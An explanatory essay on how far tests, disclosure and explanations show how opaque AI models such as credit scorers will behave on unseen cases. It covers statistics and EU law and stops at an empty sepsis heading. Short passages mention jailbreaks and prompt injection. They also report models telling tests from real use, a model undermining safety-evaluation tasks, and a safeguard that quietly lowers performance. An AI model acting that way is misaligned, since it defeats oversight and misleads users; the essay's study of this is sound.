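# What a test of an opaque AI model can show, and what transparency and explanations add

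## Models, tests and explanations: the basic terms

An AI model is opaque if, in practice, no one can work out from its design or the numbers inside it how it will behave on a new input. Many of the models that score loan applicants or sort medical scans are opaque, and so is every large language model. People therefore test these models by running them on cases with known answers and counting the errors. If a model makes few errors, what are we justified in believing about the next case, which was not in the test? How much more are we justified in believing if the developer publishes documentation, a separate program produces an explanation of the outputs, or researchers look inside the model?

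### What a model is

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. It is usually written $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that determine which output goes with which input. People choose the general form of the function, but training sets the parameters, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished model applies. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times.

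The rule may still be easy to understand if the model has few parameters. If a risk score is twice the applicant's debt ratio minus 0.1 for each year in the current job, a loan officer knows in advance that another year in the job always lowers the score by 0.1. Most current AI models, however, are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every value from the previous layer by a separate weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum (for instance, replacing any negative sum with zero). A network with 2,400 inputs and 1,000 units in its first layer has 2.4 million weights in that layer alone.

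Anyone who holds the file can print all of those weights. But the effect of one weight on the output depends on whether its unit's sum is above or below the bend, which depends on every other input, and then on all the layers that follow. Another year in the job may therefore lower one applicant's score and raise another's. Doing the arithmetic by hand for one applicant would give the same output as running the program, but it would not give a rule that covers all applicants. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, and their makers are no better placed than outsiders in this respect. *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

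A large language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An agent is a language model inside further software that lets it plan over many steps and act, for example by running programs or browsing the web. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this software scaffolding. An agent's input at each step is all the text at that point, including any web pages and files that strangers wrote.

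### A credit model and its test

Suppose a lender makes small loans and uses a model to assess applications. For each application, the model receives about 2,400 numbers, including income, existing debts, past missed payments, the sum requested, and many less obvious items such as the hour the form was submitted. It returns one number, the estimated probability that the applicant will default, meaning stop paying for at least three months in a row. The lender rejects everyone whose number is above a fixed cut-off. The example is invented, but the number of inputs is realistic. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used 59,593 applications to Monedo, a company lending in Spain, each with 2,409 features.

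It is also plausible that the people in charge cannot say how the model arrives at its numbers. Tom Mutton told a UK Parliament committee that, in a survey the Bank of England ran with the financial regulator, only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they were using.

The lender wants to know how often it makes a wrongful rejection, which means turning away someone who would have repaid. Wrongful rejections are hard to count because an applicant who gets no loan leaves no repayment record. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) discusses this as the selective labels problem, which also arises in criminal justice. The lender can use statistical methods to estimate the missing outcomes, but to observe them it has to lend to people regardless of their score and wait. Monedo did this with 1,967 applications,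 which it approved at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the normal way.

Suppose the lender in the example once ran a larger trial of this sort. For some months it granted every application, whatever the score. Later it drew 3,000 of those applications at random, none of which had been used to build the model, and ran the model on them. Several hundred scored above the cut-off for rejection, and every one of those borrowers had defaulted. The model had therefore made no wrongful rejections in 3,000 cases. (Real credit records are never this clean, but a zero keeps the arithmetic simple.) This count ignores the opposite error, a loan to someone who defaults. A model that accepted everybody would also have made no wrongful rejections, so it matters that this one scored several hundred applications above the cut-off.

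The 3,000 applications are the test set. The test distribution is the population the lender drew them from, which is all the applications from the trial months. The deployment distribution is the population the model is used on, such as next year's applications. An unseen case is any input outside the test set, whichever population it comes from.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what connects the test set to the population behind it. The test itself yields the empirical error, an average over the test set $D_e$:

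$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for case $i$ and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mistake. For the lender, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrongful rejection and 0 otherwise, so the empirical error is 0 divided by 3,000. What the lender would like to know is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average penalty over the whole population, or in this case the chance that a new application from the same population ends in a wrongful rejection. Nobody has observed that number. The empirical error is a reasonable estimate of it, Freiesleben and Zezulka argue, if the test data are independent of the model, if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. (How tightly 3,000 clean cases bound the expected error is a matter of statistics.)

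Test data can lose its independence even if no model is trained on it. If a lender tries forty models on the same 3,000 test cases and keeps the one with the fewest errors, it has used the test data to choose the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the chosen model's test error then understates its true error, sometimes by a lot.

The same distinction applies to tests of language models, though reports of those tests often don't make it clear. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, the share of right answers on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, the share expected across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized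 accuracy.

### Three kinds of unseen case

The simplest unseen case is a new draw from the tested population, here an application from the trial months that happened not to be among the 3,000. Expected error applies only to cases like this one.

An application may instead come from a changed population, for example because the lender starts to advertise to students or opens in another country, or because a recession begins. Such a change is called a covariate shift if the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a concept shift, as *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) defines it, the inputs look as they did before but the outcomes that go with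 them change. The recession is at least partly a concept shift. An applicant whose 2,400 numbers all match those of someone who repaid in the trial may now default, and the model would be wrong because it still returns the same score.

The change can be large and easy to overlook. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on previously accepted applicants put the share of bad loans among those the model would approve at about 1.4%. On a sample that represented all applicants, the share was about 21%. The change can also be too subtle to identify. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, in 2019 by imitating the original procedure for collecting pictures. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking held. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in how the two sets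 were created, so they seem to have sampled a slightly different population while trying to sample the same one.

People can also choose or shape inputs because of what the model does with them. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) classifies adversarial inputs, which are built to cause errors, as covariate shift, alongside natural and temporal changes. This is mathematically valid, but it hides a difference that matters a good deal for testing, because people don't draw these inputs at random. Suppose one odd combination of answers on the form gives any applicant a low risk score, and one honest applicant in a million happens to enter it. Randomly drawn applications would rarely reveal the flaw, but a loan broker who has found it can use it every time.

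A familiar example with language models is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) list jailbreaks among the failures that ordinary test sets do not reliably catch. Shaping an input need not be hostile. Testers do it when they deliberately search for failures, and so does an applicant who follows a newspaper's advice on filling in the form.

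### Access to a model, and four things called transparency

The lender's test was a black-box test, meaning that it used only inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors should have at least that much. One reason it gives is that a model is easier to test this way than people are. To test a company's human recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved and have them judge stacks of applications, whereas the auditor can send a model as many queries as they like. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong for current language models, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

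White-box access adds the parameters and the activations, which are the intermediate values that the units produce while the model processes an input. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also includes the training data and the records of how the developer built the model, which Casper and colleagues classify separately as "outside-the-box" access. The narrower sense is more useful, because the model itself and the history of how it was built are different pieces of evidence. Both works also recognise an intermediate level, grey-box access, but they define it differently. For Casper and colleagues it means a partial view of the internals, and for *AI Forensics* it means the logs and prompts of a firm that runs somebody else's model. The level of access does not determine whether a model is opaque. The lender owns its model and can open the file at any time, but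 still cannot predict what the model will do with the next form.

"Transparency" is an even broader term than "access". The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines algorithmic transparency to include the model's inner workings, its training and data, which features of an input affected the output, and what the model would have decided in other circumstances. A company could supply any one of these and withhold the rest, so it helps to distinguish the four.

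Disclosure is information about a model given to users, regulators or the people it affects. Developers of language models publish model cards or system cards, which describe a model's purpose, training and test results. The lender's disclosure might be a letter telling a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. The people who write these documents can only pass on what they know and are willing to tell.

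A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to the finished model. For example, Kozodoi and colleagues could not inspect the parameters of their scoring model directly, so they fitted a simple linear formula to its outputs and read the formula's coefficients instead. The most common type of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output, such as +0.12 for recent missed payments and −0.03 for income.

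A model has stated reasons of its own only if it produces language, so the credit model has none. Stated reasons may appear in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer, or in a reply to someone who asks it why. In both cases they are further outputs of the same function.

Inspecting a model's internals requires white-box access. Researchers may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, or try steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction and observing the effect on the model's behaviour. This work is usually called interpretability research.

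One of these can draw on another. The lender's letter is disclosure, but its contents may well come from a feature attribution, and the applicant can't tell whether they are right. Suppose the letter gives "short time in current job" as the main reason. This sounds sensible, since loan officers have long thought that way. But if the model would have returned the same score for the same person after ten years in the job, the explanation is plausible but false. It lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the output.

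## Kinds of opacity, and which of them disclosure removes

The lender with the 2,400-input credit model could send a rejected applicant every parameter, and the applicant still wouldn't understand the decision. Suppose a second lender applies three short rules and keeps them secret. By disclosing them on one page, it could show applicants why they failed and what would happen to anyone else who applied. Only the first model is opaque by the definition given at the start, since the second lender's own staff can work out every decision in advance. But people who complain about "black boxes" often mean secret rules like the second lender's, and disclosure helps a great deal there.

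### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

The definition that philosophers usually start from comes from work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time, according to Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. If $R(P)$ is the set of relevant elements of process $P$, then

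$$P \text{ is opaque to } X \text{ at } t \iff \text{there is some } e \in R(P) \text{ that } X \text{ does not know at } t.$$

In Humphreys's stronger notion, a process is essentially opaque to $X$ if the nature of $X$ makes it impossible for $X$ to know all of those elements. Most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run through more steps than any person or group could examine.

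Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, so one model can be opaque to an applicant and clear to the programmer who wrote it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that some writers on AI instead use the word for a property of the system, and others for the situation of the people who deal with it. The definition is easy to satisfy, since one unknown relevant element is enough, and Humphreys lets what counts as relevant vary with the kind of process. For questions about untested cases, the relevant elements are whatever someone would need to know to work out the model's output on an untried input. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, apply the definition to machine learning models and conclude that they are highly opaque, because it is extremely hard to tell which patterns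 a model with millions of weights uses to reach a prediction.

Humphreys's definition leaves open why the person doesn't know. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons in a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*. A company or state may keep the workings secret on purpose. The workings may be available, but in code or mathematics that most people aren't trained to read. Or the model may be so large, and its method so unlike human reasoning, that even a trained reader with full access cannot follow it. Burrell illustrated the third reason with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise a digit would divide the task into parts, such as looking for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's inner units do not correspond to such parts.

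Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what can still puzzle a skilled person with full access. Creel's answer is a division into three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
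- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Each kind of opacity can exist without the others. Cosmologists knew which calculation two of their standard software packages were supposed to perform, but nobody noticed the coding errors in the packages, or the field's mistaken assumptions about their accuracy, until a team compared their results. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the program would not reveal it. Creel's other example of a failure of run transparency is closer to credit. Some courts use scores that predict reoffending from a person's number of past arrests. If the police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect the difference, and a reader of the code would find nothing wrong with it without knowing how people collected the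 data.

Creel also notes that a machine learning system contains two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the system learns. In company documents, a developer can describe the first in detail (the type of network, the training method) without explaining the second. The lender in the running example knows the learning algorithm, can trace the arithmetic for a single application, and can keep a record of each run, but it lacks functional transparency of the learned rule.

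### Three hard cases

The first example is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Suppose the second lender's rules form a tree with three levels of questions and eight endpoints, each marked "accept" or "reject". Applicants see only a web form and a verdict, so the tree is opaque to them, but only because the lender keeps it secret. If the lender publishes the tree, anyone can work out the verdict on any application, including one from a country where the lender has never operated. Disclosing only the number of endpoints would also help, because a tester could then search for applications that reach each of the eight. Without that number, the tester would never know whether any endpoints remained untested.

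Publishing the tree would not show that its decisions are right. In a recession, people who pass all three questions may start to default, and the tree will keep accepting them. Complete transparency about a model shows what it will do with an unseen case, but whether that output is correct also depends on the world.

Publishing a large language model's weights removes secrecy about its parameters, though the developer may still withhold the training data. Experts can then download the model, run it repeatedly on any input, and record every intermediate value. Even with this access and expertise, they have no general rule for predicting its behaviour. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of computer tape, but its owner would not know how to find turbulence or temperature in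 it.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders choose their own test distribution instead of accepting the developer's. They can also be sure that the model they tested last month is the one they are using now, which is hard to confirm for a model on a company's servers. But each test shows only how the model behaves on the cases tested, and its behavior on the remaining cases is as hard to predict from the weights as before.

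The strangest case is a lookup table, which lists every possible input with its output. Suppose a lender asks 20 yes-or-no questions and stores a verdict for each combination of answers. The table has $2^{20}$ rows, a little over a million, or about 21,000 pages at 50 rows a page. In Creel's terms, it seems transparent in every way. The algorithm is "find the row and read off the verdict", the code is trivial, and the record of a run is one line. An applicant who has the table can find the right row in a few minutes. Yet there may be nothing to understand beyond the rows themselves. If the verdicts follow no pattern, reading the first half million doesn't help you predict the next.

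Whether the table is opaque depends on the question. One row shows what happens to a particular applicant, but finding out whether the lender ever rejects a person solely for having a short time in their job requires all the rows, and nobody can hold a million of them in mind. A computer can check every row in under a second, so anyone with an ordinary computer can answer any question about what a small published table does. But with 2,400 yes-or-no inputs, the table would need about $10^{722}$ rows, too many to store or search. A neural network with 2,400 inputs defines a table at least that long, even though the network itself fits on a laptop.

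### What disclosure can and cannot hand over

Disclosure can only pass on information that someone already has. When a model is opaque because of secrecy, someone knows the missing elements and can reveal them. When it is opaque because people lack training, someone understands the elements and can explain them in plain language. When the obstacle is complexity, what's missing is a rule short enough for a person to use and accurate enough to predict the model's outputs. Nobody has that rule, including the developer, so disclosure alone cannot remove this kind of opacity.

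Disclosure can lead to discovery. Once the weights are public, thousands of researchers can study them, and they sometimes find regularities that the developer missed. Their research then reduces the opacity, but publishing the weights doesn't determine how much they will learn. A duty to explain may also push companies toward simpler models. A lender that replaces its network with the eight-endpoint tree removes the problem, but it does so by changing the model, and the new model may be less accurate.

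The argument also limits what plain language can explain. The decision tree can be summarized faithfully because it is short. A plain summary of the 2,400-input network ("we look mainly at your income and payment history") has to leave out nearly all the interactions between inputs, so it will be wrong about some applicants, and an applicant who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong about them.

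Disclosure can still help readers judge how a model will do on unseen cases, and the most useful thing disclosed is often a fact about the test. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, the model looked far safer on previously accepted applicants than on a sample of everyone who applied. If a lender discloses only the better figure, readers may wrongly assume it holds for all applicants. If the lender adds that the test covered only accepted applicants, readers know not to extend the figure to the rest. This is easy to disclose and requires no insight into the network.

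### Who receives what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes its heaviest ordinary duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems by use and includes those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it, but a lender that builds its own model is both.

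*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, the level of accuracy that the provider measured in testing and that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The provider must describe performance on specific groups and the data used for training and testing only "when appropriate", and must supply information for explaining outputs only "where applicable".

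The phrase about expected accuracy matters most for cases the provider has not tested, because it makes the provider commit to a figure for them. The deployer can then compare its customers with the population described in the instructions. If the provider tested the model on salaried applicants and the lender plans to advertise to students, the lender knows that the stated accuracy may not hold for students.

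Affected people's right to an explanation comes from *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text; Article 13 gives them nothing. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision about someone on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 contains nothing about accuracy figures or test populations.

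Regulators can see more. Article 74 of the Act as adopted in 2024 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it, access to a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can also demand source code if other checks have been insufficient. This last power is limited for a neural network, because the code describes the training and the arithmetic, while the learned rule is in the parameters. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority.

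| Party | What it has or receives | What it can check about unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Parameters, data, and records of training and testing | Error on new draws from the tested population, and on any changed population for which it can find data |
| Deployer | Instructions with stated accuracy, limits and purpose | Whether its customers resemble the tested population; later, whether the stated accuracy holds for those whose outcomes it sees |
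| Regulator | Documentation, data sets and sometimes source code | Whether the tests support the stated accuracy, and which groups the tests left out |
| Affected person | An account of the system's role and the main elements of one decision | Whether the facts about them are correct; very little about anyone else, or about themselves in other circumstances |

Even the developer, at the top of the table, can only test more cases. The deployer can later check outcomes only for the applicants it approved (the selective labels problem), so it will find defaults but no wrongful rejections.

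Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the Omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

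Article 86 falls under that general date, and the *Article 86* page of the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as its start. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A rejected applicant who invokes Article 86 today can cite the general date, and the lender can reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The amended provision on dates does not resolve this conflict.

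Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On a literal reading, a private lender that installs a credit model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could remain exempt from both articles indefinitely.

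### A credit score before the Court of Justice

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not provide one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 on what "meaningful information" means for a credit score.

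A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had arrived at the assessment, and the company resisted further disclosure on the ground that its method was a trade secret. The Vienna court that referred the case noted that the information the company had given CK suggested good credit, which seemed to contradict the refusal.

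The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be adequate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not automatically exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

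In Burrell's terms, the ruling addresses secrecy by weakening it as a defence, at least before a judge, and lack of training by rejecting disclosures that only a specialist could read. The word "actually" also rules out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. Complexity is harder for a court to address, because if no short set of principles describes what the network does, the company cannot truthfully state one, even if it is willing to.

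The Court's suggestion about changed data offers a way around this, because a company can follow it without understanding its model. The company changes one entry, runs the model again, and reports, for example, that the model would have accepted the applicant with €300 more in monthly income. This statement about an unseen case is exactly true of the model if the company has run that case. But it covers only that one change, and not an applicant who has also changed jobs, since in a neural network the effect of one input depends on the others. For a model with 2,400 inputs, trying a single change to each input takes 2,400 runs, and trying every pair of those changes takes 2,878,800. CK could check the company's statement only by earning more and applying again, and by then the company might have updated the model.

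### What a frontier system card lets outsiders check

The system cards of the most capable language models can run to hundreds of pages and may include findings from inspecting a model's internals. The developer decides most of what a card includes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in 2026 by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

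The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that its public interface did not offer. Anthropic had also shut down both models for all users after a US export control order, so outsiders could not run their own black-box tests at the time, and readers of the card had only the developer's account.

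An unrepeatable result may still be correct, but it is hard to say what population it applies to. If a model reached a high score with a testing program and a computing budget that no customer has, customers are using a different system on a different distribution of tasks. Simula also reported that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Customers who trigger the safeguard would get worse results than they would expect from the benchmark, and would have no way of knowing why.

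Simula's researchers are more critical of how Anthropic's card presents bad news. The UK government's AI safety institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The card includes these results, but the researchers say it gives them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They credit Anthropic with giving more information than its competitors about rival models and about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, but note that even there it had stopped disclosing certain details.

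The criticism is fair, but it also shows that the card was partly useful. Simula could point to the regressions because Anthropic had published them. A company that wants an agent built on Mythos 5 to read files from customers can learn from the card that it should worry more about hidden instructions than it did with the previous model. It still can't learn how often an attack on its own agent would succeed, because attackers will write their instructions for that agent rather than for the developer's test. Similarly, a sevenfold increase could take a behaviour from 0.1% of tasks to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so readers also need the underlying rates and a description of the tasks before drawing any conclusion about their own.

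### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

A company that explains a rejection usually has reasons to prefer one explanation to another. It would rather avoid a discrimination claim, keep its method from competitors, and discourage an appeal. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues call a context adversarial if the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests, and they argue that most situations in which the law requires explanations are adversarial.

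Their next premise is that post-hoc explanations are highly ambiguous. Different methods, or the same method with different settings, give different explanations of one decision, and there is usually no agreed standard for which is correct. Because the provider chooses the method and settings, it can pick the explanation that suits it without falsifying anything. The recipient sees only the result and cannot detect the choice. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot deliver the transparency the law is meant to bring about.

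Even when everyone understands a model, two arithmetically correct explanations of the same decision can give different main reasons. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.2 for each missed payment and falls by 0.1 for each €1,000 of monthly income, and an applicant has one missed payment and earns €2,000. A feature attribution often compares the applicant with a reference person. If the lender uses its average approved borrower, who has no missed payments and earns €3,000, the missed payment contributes 0.2 and income 0.1, so the lender's letter to the applicant will give the missed payment as the main reason. If it uses the average of all applicants, who also earns €3,000 but has 0.8 missed payments, the contributions are 0.04 and 0.1, and the letter will give income as the main reason.

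A regulator could prescribe an explanation method and check that companies use it properly. Bordt and colleagues respond that an examiner with enough access to verify the explanations could use that access to test the model directly, and would learn more. This seems right for regulators who want to find out how a model behaves, but it leaves out the applicant, who has no such access and will get at most a letter.

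Defenders of disclosure can reply that predicting the model was never the main purpose. The Court of Justice tied the right to information to the right to contest an automated decision, and a person can contest a decision without being able to predict the next one. If the letter mentions a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can prove the mistake with a bank statement. Disclosure also creates a record that someone must answer for. A provider that has stated an expected accuracy cannot easily claim later that it promised nothing, and the Omnibus allows fines for giving the EU's AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. People decided that the network was fit to judge loan applications, and others can ask them for their evidence even if the network itself is opaque.

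*Seeing without knowing*, in a list of ten limits to transparency, criticises the assumption that being able to see a system by itself gives someone the power to govern it. An applicant who spots an error needs someone at the lender with the authority to correct it. Contestation also works much better for some disclosures than for others. The applicant knows whether the missed payment is theirs, so they can check a list of the facts the lender used. They do not know whether the missed payment moved the score, and if the lender chose that reason from several candidates, they may use their appeal to dispute something that made little difference. The reply therefore succeeds for disclosed data and stated test results, which someone can compare with records. Bordt and colleagues' objection still stands for disclosed reasons unless someone with access to the model checks those reasons.

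## What a passed test shows by statistics alone

Suppose the lender publishes the full result of a test on 3,000 applications drawn at random from the trial months, with no wrongful rejections. A reader who knows nothing else about the model can work out how often it might wrongly reject other applications from those months. The calculation would be the same for a neural network, a decision tree or a human loan officer, because it doesn't depend on how they reach their decisions.

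### No failures in n cases

Let $p$ be the true failure rate, here the chance that a random application from the trial population ends in a wrongful rejection. One application passes with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent applications all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 1%, the chance that 3,000 applications all pass would be about one in 12 trillion, so we can reject that rate. If $p$ were 0.01%, they would all pass about three times in four, so the test gives no reason to reject 0.01%.

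The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest rate that survives is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 cases this gives 0.1%, or 1,000 good borrowers wrongly rejected per million applications. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish a flawless model from one that makes errors at this rate.

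The 95% confidence in this bound describes the method. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, a test of this size would find no failures at most about one time in 20. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test. Someone who knows that every comparable model fails on about 1% of applications should probably suspect a mistake in the test before believing the result.

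### When the test finds some failures

Most tests find failures. Hoeffding's inequality covers them, and it works for any penalty between 0 and 1, including partial marks for an answer. With the empirical error $\hat{R}$ and expected error $R$ from before,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R}-R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is about 2.5 percentage points for 3,000 cases. If the lender had found 60 wrongful rejections, an empirical error of 2%, it could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 4.5%.

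That bound is loose because the inequality allows for penalties that vary as much as possible. Rare yes-or-no failures vary much less, and an exact calculation for 60 failures in 3,000 gives a range of roughly 1.5% to 2.6%. The difference is largest when a test finds no failures. Hoeffding's margin shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many cases, whereas halving the bound for zero failures takes twice as many.

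### The cost of ruling out rare failures

By the same formula, a claim that failures are rarer than $p$ needs about $3/p$ cases without a failure. To claim fewer than one wrongful rejection per million applications, the lender would need about 3 million such cases. Running the model on that many applications is easy, but checking its decisions means lending to all 3 million applicants. If the lender found one wrongful rejection, the same 3 million cases would support only a claim of fewer than about 1.6 per million.

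Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would need even more miles because they would cause fewer deaths to count. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

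Aircraft software has to meet an even stricter standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

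Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could reach the standard sooner by repairing each fault as they find it and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from a real programming experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the standard, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time drops to 16 days. The credit model is nearly as quick to run, but the lender would still have to wait months or years to check the results. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

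### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures treat the cases as independent draws. If brokers submitted the lender's applications in batches of ten near-identical forms, and the model treated every form in a batch alike, the test would contain only 300 independent cases, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 1%. A language-model benchmark with ten rewordings of each question has the same weakness, and a reader can't detect it from the total number of questions.

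The marking also has to be right. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must decide whether each output is correct, and that this can take much longer than producing it. If the lender's records missed half of all wrongful rejections, a test that recorded no failures would put the bound at 0.2%. A marker that wrongly flags one good output in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every failure that happens once in a million, and someone would have to recheck every flag to find the real failure.

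The bound also applies only to the population the trial sampled. Suppose 5% of next year's applicants are students, and the trial included none. The test puts no limit on the failure rate among students, so the overall rate could be as high as about 5.1%. Testing three million applications from the trial months without a failure would lower the bound for everyone else to one in a million, but the overall rate could still be as high as about 5%.

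### A sepsis model in new hospitals

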